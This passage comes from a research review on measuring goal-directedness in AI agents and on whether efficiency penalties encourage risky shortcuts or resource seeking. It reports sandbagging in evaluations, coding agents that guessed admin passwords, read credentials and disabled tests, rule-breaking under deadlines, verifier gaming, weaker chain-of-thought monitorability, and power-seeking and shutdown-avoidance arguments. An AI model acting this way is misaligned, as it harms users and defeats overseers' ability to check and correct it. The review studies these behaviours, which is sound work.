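| Random choice | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Full use of its abilities | 17.0 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Actual tower | 16.2 cm | 15.9 cm |
| GD | 1.2/2.0 = 0.6 | 0.9/1.0 = 0.9 |

The strong agent builds taller towers but gets the lower score.

### What happened with the blocks

Everitt and colleagues used this tower task and three others in Blocksworld, a simple text environment. The agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. To find R_full, they first had the agent only estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers, adding the errors from that test to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest.

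In another task, the agent had to choose how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A harder version also required it to build the towers, while the software replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined measuring, choosing and building.

Most of the eight models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results could not rule out that they had. The clearest weakness was in measuring, where every model took fewer readings per block when it had to build something than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro took a single reading of each of five blocks, wrote that it should probably take more, and then built its towers without doing so. For blocks of 8 and 9 cm, one reading of each gives the wrong order about 20% of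 the time, compared with about 5% when four readings of each are averaged.

A score based on action counts would reward Gemini for those missing readings. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing a different goal quite well.

They also checked whether the models did worse simply because the full tasks involved longer conversations. When they gave the Gemini models the parts one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model fell well short of its measured ability.

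The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. But all the tasks involved stacking at most five blocks, and the models are old, with the newest dating from February 2025. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with current models.

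### Other reasons for falling short

An agent might have every skill a task needs and still be unable to combine them. In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) studied this in six small models. When a model failed a mathematics problem, they gave it the answer to the first step, then the second, and so on until it could finish. In their example, a model can do the final multiplication when given the result of the preceding subtraction, but fails when it has to do both. Testing such a model on separate skills would overestimate R_full, so its low GD would look like weak pursuit.

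This explanation doesn't fit Gemini's single readings very well, since the model wrote down what it should do and then didn't do it. Everitt and colleagues also found that models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach the full tasks. But a model can know the steps and still be unable to carry them out together. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, describes it as an open question whether difficulty in combining skills is inherent in language models or comes from how developers train them.

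Newer models also leave abilities unused. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) tested medical agents with access to written guidance. In one run, a model opened the guidance, called the relevant rule "unambiguous", and then used a formula it had memorised instead. The same model answered correctly when given more help applying the guidance. Encouraging models to use relevant guidance closed only a small part of the gap. Changing the harness shifted one model's accuracy by up to 39 percentage points, so a low score may not be due to the model alone.

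The recent work most similar to the Blocksworld study is *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It used benchmark scores for seven abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, to predict how well 15 models would carry out simulated banking tasks. Claude models tended to do better than predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than predicted. Gemini scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on all seven abilities but lower on all seven measures of how well the models did the work, including planning, choosing actions and recovering from mistakes.

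This reversal isn't clear evidence that Gemini pursued the goal less fully. Guo and colleagues predict each model's performance from how other companies' models perform, so they aren't comparing the model with its own best performance. Gemini may lack a skill that banking tasks need and the seven benchmarks don't measure.

An agent can also fall short because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes and used probes to decode its internal map of the walls, the goal and its own position. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been correct.

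That figure probably overstates how many mistakes came from a wrong map. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even an unrelated map would make many wrong moves look right. In mazes with only one route, the figure was 37%. The decoded maps were also rough, and the agent's moves matched the best route on the true map more often than they matched the best route on the decoded map.

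Another of their tests is better evidence of weak pursuit. The agent solved every maze in which it needed a key to open a locked door. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key on 17% of runs, although it could evidently solve the harder mazes with the door.

### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

Everitt and colleagues' measure requires a known goal and a task that divides neatly into parts. An earlier measure that Everitt helped develop, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), requires neither. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) base MEG on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much better a candidate goal predicts behaviour than chance does.

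To calculate it, they imagine a range of agents that pursue the goal with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to. They find the imaginary agent that best predicts the real one. For a single choice among n options,

MEG = average of ln p(action) − ln(1/n)

where p(action) is the probability that the best-fitting imaginary agent gives to the action the real agent took.

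In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting imaginary mouse does the same. If p is its probability of making the real mouse's choice, the average of ln p is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Choosing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that turns at random scores 0.

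Now suppose that a wrong turn leads to a dead end, after which the mouse comes back and chooses again.

| Chance of turning towards the cheese | MEG per choice | Average tries | Gets the cheese within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.19 | 5 | 89.3% |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 80% | 0.19 | 1.25 | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 | 100% |

The mouse that turns at random always reaches the cheese by brute force if nobody stops it, yet it scores 0 on every choice. The top row shows that a mouse that mostly avoids the cheese scores as high as one that mostly approaches it. To tell them apart, MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the score a minus sign when an agent does worse than chance.

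MEG does not distinguish poor ability from weak pursuit of the goal. A mouse with poor eyesight that does its best and a mouse with perfect eyesight that often wanders off could both turn the right way 80% of the time and score 0.19. If a researcher tested their eyesight first, Everitt and colleagues' formula could divide each mouse's improvement over chance by the improvement its eyesight allows. The first mouse would score (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1 and the second (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

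An easy task can also lower MEG. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to as many as four, which lowered the score of an agent that behaved perfectly. When many ways of behaving lead to success, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

MEG has the advantage that researchers can calculate it for goals nobody gave the agent. For example, they could check whether a video recommender behaves as if it were trying to change its users' tastes. But they would have to run different policies in the recommender's environment, and the calculation may be impractical outside small simulations.

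### Does the goal depend on who is describing it?

When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because researchers have to choose among such descriptions. On this view, a score like MEG shows only how well a researcher's model fits the system.

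*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about agency in general. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°C", so an observer needs another principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG has the same problem, because any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions.

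Researchers who look inside an agent still have to decide what counts as goal-directed. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a program to recognise goal-directedness from a language model's internal activity. They first had to decide which models to treat as more goal-directed. They chose models trained on feedback about only a few words of each text, by analogy with agents that earn reward in only a few situations.

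A measurement that depends on a researcher's choices can arguably still be useful, provided the researcher states them. For example, a passenger walking down a train has different speeds relative to the train and the track, and both can be measured. Everitt and colleagues state the goal in the prompt and list the abilities they tested, and MEG requires researchers to name the outcomes they think the agent cares about. Two laboratories that make the same choices can compare their results. Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept this use, as long as researchers state their assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

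The reply doesn't help when two descriptions fit equally well. If the cheese is always in a yellow dish, the mouse scores 0.69 for both "reach the cheese" and "reach the yellow dish". To tell the goals apart, a researcher would have to put the cheese in a blue dish and see where the mouse goes, just as devaluation tests change a reward to see whether behaviour follows. This matters for AI agents because two goals that fit equally well in testing could lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

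### Doing badly on purpose

All these measures assume that the agent isn't trying to influence its score. Arghal and colleagues cite research on models that underperform in evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight, but consider the evidence for deliberate scheming limited and often anecdotal.

If the strong agent in the tower example holds back only when building towers, it still scores 0.6, the same as an agent that stops measuring too soon out of habit. If it also makes deliberate errors when the testers measure its abilities, they might conclude that the best tower it can build is 16.2 cm. Its score would then be 1.2/1.2 = 1, and it would look like a weaker agent doing its best.

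## Does rewarding efficiency encourage risky shortcuts?

An agent can also look inefficient because it is being careful. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short route takes 4 steps, with a 5% chance of an accident on the last step. An accident loses the robot 12 points, including whatever it would have earned at the goal. The safe route takes 10 steps and has no risk of an accident.

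If training applies a penalty of c points per action, the robot loses an average of 4c + 0.05 × 12 = 4c + 0.6 points on the short route and 10c on the safe route. The short route loses fewer points once c exceeds 0.1, so a higher penalty per action can make the robot take the risk even though the accident is as bad as before. The designer can counter this by raising the accident penalty. If it is 120 points instead of 12, the short route loses fewer points only when c exceeds 1.

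SPL, RHAE and cost-of-pass don't allow that adjustment, because none of them counts the harm from the accident. The table compares the two routes, assuming a human baseline of 10 actions, a single-level game and a price of one cent per step.

| Measure | Short route | Safe route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, c = 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Safe |
| Average cost, c = 0.2 | 1.40 | 2.00 | Short |
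| SPL | 0.95 | 0.40 | Short |
| RHAE, level score | 1.09 | 1.00 | Short |
| RHAE, game score | 0.95 | 1.00 | Safe |
| Cost-of-pass | 4.2 cents | 10 cents | Short |

SPL gives every failed run a zero, whether the robot stopped in a corridor or fell down the stairs and hit someone. The short route would still score higher on average with a 59% chance of an accident, however severe the accident. Reporting collisions separately helps people compare robots, but it doesn't change what a robot learns if SPL is its only reward.

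RHAE's level score favours the short route. The robot can earn up to 1.15 for beating the human baseline, so its expected score is up to about 1.09 (0.95 × 1.15), or 1.26 with the higher cap in ARC Prize's equation. But the game score is capped at 1, which removes the incentive to take the risk, because the extra speed adds nothing and the 5% chance of failure still lowers the expected score.

This protection is easily lost. Suppose the game has an earlier level, where the robot scored 0.64, and the level with the two routes counts twice as much. The safe route then gives a game score of (0.64 + 2 × 1)/3 = 0.88. The short route gives 0.98 if it works and 0.21 if it doesn't, or 0.94 on average, because the extra speed makes up for the earlier shortfall. A cap also gives no protection if the safe route is slower than the human baseline. With a baseline of 5 actions, the safe route in the single-level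 game would score only 0.25.

### Two grids from textbooks

Sutton and Barto's textbook has a well-known example called cliff walking. An agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The quickest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while the route along the top row takes 17.

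During training, the agent moves at random 10% of the time so that it keeps exploring. One learning method, Q-learning, values each move as if the agent would always choose the best move afterwards, and it learns the route along the edge. Another, Sarsa, takes the random moves into account and learns a longer route away from the cliff. Q-learning finds the better route for an agent that never moves at random, but it earns less reward during training because its agent keeps falling. A random move goes downwards a quarter of the time, so the chance of falling is 2.5% at each step along the edge and about 22% over ten steps.

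Both methods face the same step cost. Efficiency is dangerous here only because Q-learning's values leave out the agent's own mistakes.

In a grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, even an agent that accounts for the chance of slipping takes more risks as the penalty for each step rises. The grid has 4 columns and 3 rows, with one blocked square in the middle row. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square beneath it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. A move into a wall or the blocked square leaves the agent where it is.

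With a step cost below about 0.022, the best policy takes no risks. The table lists some of the ways the best policy changes as the step cost rises, based on an exact solution of the grid.

| Step cost above | Where the agent is | What it starts to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | Corner below the −1 exit | Walks left, instead of pushing against the bottom wall until it slips left |
| 0.027 | Left of the −1 exit | Walks up, instead of pushing against the blocked square until it slips away |
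| 0.045 | Bottom row, third column | Passes beside the −1 exit (3 moves), instead of going the long way round (7 moves) |
| 0.085 | Bottom row, second column | Takes the same shortcut (4 moves instead of 6) |
| 0.453 | Corner below the −1 exit | Walks into the −1 exit on purpose |
| 1.650 | Left of the −1 exit | Walks into the −1 exit on purpose |

The textbook's usual step penalty is 0.04, just below the level where the agent stops taking the long way round from the third column. A designer who raised it to 0.05 to speed the agent up might not expect it to start walking past the trap. At the highest step penalties, the agent enters the trap if that ends the run sooner than reaching the goal.

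### How ecologists put a price on danger

Animals face the same choice whenever the best food is in the open. In 1988 the ecologist Joel Brown extended the marginal value theorem to include danger. His rule is that a forager should leave a patch when

harvest rate = energy cost + predation cost + missed opportunities.

All four terms are in joules per second. The predation cost is the chance of being killed in the next second, multiplied by the amount of energy that would be worth as much to the animal as its future. Brown proposed measuring this cost through the giving-up density, the amount of food left when the animal stops foraging.

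In the earlier patch of 100 J, an animal gains a tenth of the remaining energy each second. Suppose feeding uses 1 J per second and the animal misses opportunities worth another 1 J per second. With no predators, it should leave when its harvest rate falls to 2 J per second, with 20 J left in the patch. If it also has a 1 in 100,000 chance per second of being killed, and its future is worth 200,000 J, its expected loss from predation is 2 J per second. It should then leave when its harvest rate falls to 4 J per second, with 40 J left.

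Researchers measure this in the field by mixing seeds into trays of sand and counting the seeds left after a night. If two trays differ only in their exposure to predators, the difference in leftovers shows how much food the animals will give up for safety. Rodents commonly leave more seeds in the open than under bushes, which would look inefficient if scored only by energy gained per second.

How much danger an animal should accept also depends on what it has to lose. Pattrick and colleagues point out that a solitary bee that dies loses far more of its chance to pass on its genes than a colony worker does, so avoiding predators should matter more to the solitary bee. Hunger makes avoiding predators matter less. If each joule becomes four times as valuable to the animal in the seed example, its future is worth only 50,000 J, the predation cost falls to 0.5 J per second, and it should stay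 until 25 J remain.

### When a starving animal should gamble

Hunger can also make a variable food supply attractive. Suppose a small bird needs 10 seeds by dusk to survive the night. One place always provides 8 seeds, and another provides 4 or 12 with equal probability. Both average 8, but the bird can survive only by choosing the variable place, where it has an even chance. If the steady place provided 12 and the variable one 8 or 16, the bird should choose the steady place. Under this energy-budget rule, an animal should gamble when the average isn't enough to survive and otherwise play safe.

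The best-known support comes from an experiment that Thomas Caraco and colleagues published in 1980. Yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, preferred a constant number of seeds when they were gaining enough energy and a variable number when they weren't. In 2016 Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh found a similar pattern in pea plants with their roots split between two pots. The plants grew more root in the pot with the variable supply when nutrients were scarce on average, and more in the pot with the constant supply when nutrients were plentiful. Since plants can't plan, this kind of risk-taking doesn't require planning.

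Many other experiments don't fit the rule. In a 1996 review, Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson found that animals usually avoid variable amounts of food but prefer variable delays, and that hunger often doesn't reverse either preference. The rule should matter most for small animals that could starve overnight, since larger animals with fat reserves rarely face such a sharp threshold. Its arithmetic is correct where there is a threshold, but it doesn't reliably predict how animals choose in general.

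A hard step budget does create a sharp threshold. With only 9 steps left, the robot cannot reach the goal by the safe route. The short route is then better than stopping if reaching the goal is worth more than 0.6 points, even without a step cost. A tenth step, or some credit for stopping and explaining why, would remove the reason to take the risk.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents that must stop when a budget runs out. In its example, an assistant gains or loses points depending on how satisfied a user is, and the user ends the conversation if the total reaches zero. The assistant has 10 points and one answer left to give.

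| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average as the assistant counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant can't lose more than its 10 points, so a penalty of 100 counts as a penalty of 10 and the extreme answer looks best. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would change nothing. The designer would have to make a safe alternative more rewarding to prevent the gamble. SPL has a similar flaw, since a run can't score below zero.

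Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a small budget encourages an agent to gamble when little time is left, but to be cautious when it has a long future, because an agent that survives can keep earning. Under the energy-budget rule, the starving bird gambles because playing safe would kill it, whereas the assistant gambles because somebody else bears most of the loss. The proofs assume a perfectly rational agent that knows the odds, so they show what an incentive favours, not what a language model will do.

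### Do fewer actions mean less danger?

ARC Prize is more optimistic. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* argues that counting actions also accounts for risk, because an agent that takes fewer actions is less exposed to hazards.

Taking fewer actions lowers risk when every action is equally dangerous. If each action has a 1% chance of causing an accident, 4 actions carry a 3.9% risk and 10 carry a 9.6% risk. This doesn't hold for the robot, because all the danger lies on the short route. It can also fail when the extra action is a safety check. If a harmless check halves the danger of the other 4 actions, the agent takes 5 actions instead of 4, but its risk falls from 3.9% to about 2%.

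Coding agents that get stuck are one example that supports ARC Prize's position. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models software repair tasks with obstacles, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. Each agent had 80 steps. The researchers marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know what the obstacle required, on average after about 7.5 steps. When only outside help could solve the problem, 98.6% of runs reached that point, but about a third continued until they ran out of steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords, read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

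Every detected unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. This is partly because about nine-tenths of the allowed steps come after that point. Still, an agent that had stopped there would have made none of these requests.

Penalizing each step might not be the best way to make an agent stop. Disabling a failing test can take fewer steps than repairing the code, so an agent under pressure to finish quickly might do it sooner. Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards completed tasks, and they had more success giving agents another acceptable way to finish. When they added a tool for asking a human for help, the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents also made a few requests for help on tasks they could have completed.

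Agents could sometimes take fewer actions with little harm. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studied Qwen3.6-27B repairing software. With one harness, the agent saw one of its own tests pass in 60% of runs. It then ran 18 more commands on average, mostly further tests and cleanup. These extra commands made up 27% of the cost of all runs. In 80% to 87% of the runs with a passing test, the agent submitted the repair it had when the test passed. In the others it changed the repair, so a rule that always stopped at the passing test could lose some improvements.

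*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) proposes judging extra work by whether it raises the chance of success enough to justify its cost. Suppose an attempt costs $1.00 and succeeds half the time, and more testing would add 10 cents and raise the success rate to 60%. The cost per success falls from $2.00 to $1.83, so the testing is worth its cost. But this measure would count a check as waste if it prevented a rare disaster without raising the success rate.

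### Training models to think in fewer tokens

Most direct experiments on language models reward shorter reasoning rather than fewer actions. Reasoning costs money, and a model can often reach the same answer with less of it. Shortening it could be unsafe if the model also drops reasoning that kept it from doing harm or that let people see why it acted.

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with versions that reasoned more briefly. One method, L1, puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes the model during training for missing it. Another adds "Be concise" to the instructions, and a third, TokenSkip, removes less important tokens from the reasoning. The researchers also designed a training method meant to shorten reasoning without weakening safety. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B.

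| Version | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmful agent tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% |
| L1, exact length | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| "Be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% |
| Safety-aware training | 65.0% | 55.4% |

L1 training did the most damage, although it also made the model better at abstaining from questions it couldn't answer. With 400 harmful prompts, a 10-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but drops of 3 or 4 points could be. The 6-point rise in harmful agent tasks is also uncertain, because it comes from 176 variations on only 44 tasks.

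Something other than brevity may have caused the damage. The study compared L1 with the original model, not with a model that had received similar training without a length target, and further training of almost any kind can make a model respond less safely. The instruction "Be concise" barely changed the rate of safe responses on two smaller models. On another 8-billion-parameter model, the safety-aware method raised the rate of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%.

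A separate question is whether a model's shorter reasoning still explains its answers. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on mathematics problems with three kinds of length pressure. L1 gave the model a target length, ThinkPrune cut off any answer that exceeded a limit, and a third method rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. They used three different targets for L1, which made 15 combinations of model and training setup.

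To measure faithfulness, the researchers had other models predict how the trained model would answer a related question, with and without its reasoning. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. If the reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, for example, the score is 12/40, or 30%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. After L1 training, Olmo3-7B wrote about 70% less reasoning and its faithfulness score fell from 38.4% to about 21%. Scores fell mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, not because they left information out. In one task, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose blood glucose was in the diabetic range. After L1 training with a medium target, it did so only 91% of the time, and its answers for other patients became more erratic. Its reasoning still named glucose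 as the main factor. In one of the four combinations without a significant drop, reasoning became 65% shorter and the score rose slightly.

The researchers also tested whether the reasoning would reveal an improper influence. They added a hint to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer, and used a monitoring model to detect when the hint had changed the answer. Most training methods only slightly reduced the monitor's score, which has a maximum of 1, but the shortest target, 512 tokens, reduced it by more than 0.2 on all three models. With that target, the monitor classified Qwen3-8B as having ignored the hint in 40% of the responses that gave the hinted answer, up from 6%. In one example, the original model's response gave the hint as its reason, while the trained model's response gave a medical argument for the same wrong answer.

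So heavy compression can make a model report less about why it chose an answer, but it doesn't always. When the influence was the user's opinion rather than a medical hint, the monitor's score never fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The reduction in the reasoning's length predicted the loss, but its final length did not. None of these tests involved complex agent tasks, in which a model might have much more to leave out.

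Brief reasoning may also be harder for a weaker model to follow, which matters if developers use cheap models as monitors. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening parts of reasoning by 12 larger ones and checked how often the small models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 and wrote fairly concisely, but its reasoning was the second least helpful. The least helpful reasoning came from Magistral-Small, one of the briefest models.

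The pattern has exceptions. Gemma-3-12B wrote the least, 686 tokens on average, and ranked seventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking gave the most helpful reasoning, though it was wordy, and it was also among the most accurate. The 12 models differ in many ways besides how much they write, so the comparison can't show that training for brevity made any of them harder to follow.

The form of the penalty also matters. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a penalty on total length reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, while a penalty aimed at the least useful steps shortened the reasoning and gave the best accuracy. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a system that suggests search queries, explains that an answer may be short because the request was simple or because the model gave a popular answer without using the input. Constant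 length pressure doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it eventually removed the system's visible reasoning faster than the system could learn to work without it.

A simple length penalty sometimes works well. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a model judged, yes or no, whether a story was flawed. The researchers subtracted up to half a point from its reward in proportion to response length, and the model became more accurate and more efficient. They suspect such a penalty would be harder to balance for long-form writing.

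### Deadlines and blocked options

Two experiments placed agents under time limits and other pressures, although neither isolated the effect of saving time. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents goals that conflicted with their rules. In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. When it found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, it decided to book a flight as an exception. When the task was worded without urgency, it reported that no permitted route was available.

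| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

All five models broke more rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically trade safety for success, but only GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B reached more goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke many more rules and still did worse, which looks more like a general decline than a successful trade. Asking GPT-4o to review its plan for violations didn't help.

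*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a harmful one that could both complete the task, warned them against the harmful one, and made the safe tool return an error every time. It then applied one of six kinds of pressure, including time limits, lost resources and threats to the agent's survival. All six made agents choose the harmful tool more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79.0% of scenarios under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name.

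In both experiments, the agent often had to choose between breaking a rule and failing, like the robot with 9 steps left rather than the robot that can take either route. The models are also old. None of these experiments ran a more direct test, which would train two copies of a current agent on the same tasks, one with a penalty for each step and one without, and count the safety checks each skips. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the Blocksworld models that stopped measuring too soon, perhaps because their training had favoured quick answers.

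### Shortcuts without any pressure to save effort

Agents also take shortcuts when they aren't rewarded for speed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as behaviour that earns a high score while doing worse at what the designer wanted. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a test so that its faulty program passes.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound. The models had to find the rule behind the labels, such as "eastbound trains have a red car", but some just listed the eastbound trains by name. A checker that tested only whether the labels came out right accepted the list. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the answer again, since a real rule would still work with the new names.

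GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. If models took shortcuts mainly to reduce reasoning, the number should have fallen as effort increased. The researchers also trained two copies of another model, changing only the checker. The copy with the lax checker learned to exploit it, while the copy whose answers had to remain correct after renaming did not.

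The fix in that case was a better check on the answer. Changing the penalty for effort would have left the loophole open. In the two-route example, if a 12-point penalty reflects how bad the accident is, a robot that takes the short route when the step cost is above 0.1 is doing what the designer asked, not exploiting a loophole. If the penalty should be 1,000 points, the reward is wrong, and taking the short route is reward hacking that the step cost encourages.

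## Does rewarding efficiency encourage agents to acquire resources?

An agent that loses points for every step can save steps by taking a dangerous route, or by first acquiring something that speeds up the rest of its work, such as a better tool, more computing power or access to someone else's account. Whether the penalty encourages it to acquire such resources depends largely on how much work it expects to do.

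In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully, partly because they will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot. The robot needs computing power and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to get these resources early, so that it can use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them.

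The argument depends on several premises. The robot must choose actions because they further its goal, and extra resources must help with that goal more than acquiring them sets it back. Nothing else that affects the robot's choices, such as a requirement to obey the law, can outweigh the gain. For the conclusion to apply to AI systems in general, these premises must also hold for most of the goals a system might have.

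### Why keeping options open helps with most goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They define an agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in the state, and V(s, γ) is the total reward the agent would collect from there by acting optimally. Each step the agent waits for a reward multiplies its value by γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present reward, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front turns the remaining total into a weighted average per step.

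Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5. An agent that can move between two rooms and stay in the better one has a power of 0.67, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

The proofs work by swapping rewards between states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a game can end with death, a cherry or an apple, and that these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Death is worth most in only two of the six possible orders. Swapping death's value with that of either fruit turns each of those two orders into one that favours survival.

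Looking further ahead can strengthen the tendency. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and it can stay in any room but not in the corridor. If it cares only about the next step, it compares shutting down with being in the corridor and prefers each for half of all random goals. If it cares only about the long run, it compares shutting down with the best of the three rooms and enters the corridor for 75% of goals. Turner and colleagues' most widely applicable theorem covers only this long-run case. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the tendency to keep options open extends to accumulating resources.

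### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal behaviour, which real agents rarely achieve in complex environments. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects more fundamentally that resources may help with most goals even if most agents wouldn't do whatever it takes to get them. Money would help Thorstad with many things, for example, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it. An agent may also want some resources without wanting enough of them to disempower humanity.

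Thorstad also argues that we can't predict which goals an agent will have by counting the possible ones. Someone who sees an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of ranking these four outcomes put a crime first, but most people's upbringing doesn't give them a ranking at random.

The count also depends on how we describe the options. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 12 states and the agent's alternative is the three rooms, Dreamland contains the best state for 12/15, or 80%, of random goals. By the same reasoning that led us to expect agents to avoid shutdown, we should now expect them to stay in Dreamland forever. A sensible agent would presumably see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown,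 in which case the number of states is a poor guide to whether it would choose either.

Turner and Tadepalli answer the objection about optimality by showing that the tendency extends to any decision-making method that can be redirected from one set of outcomes to a larger one by swapping its inputs. Even choosing at random qualifies, though always picking the same action doesn't. They still count possible settings and don't establish which ones training would produce.

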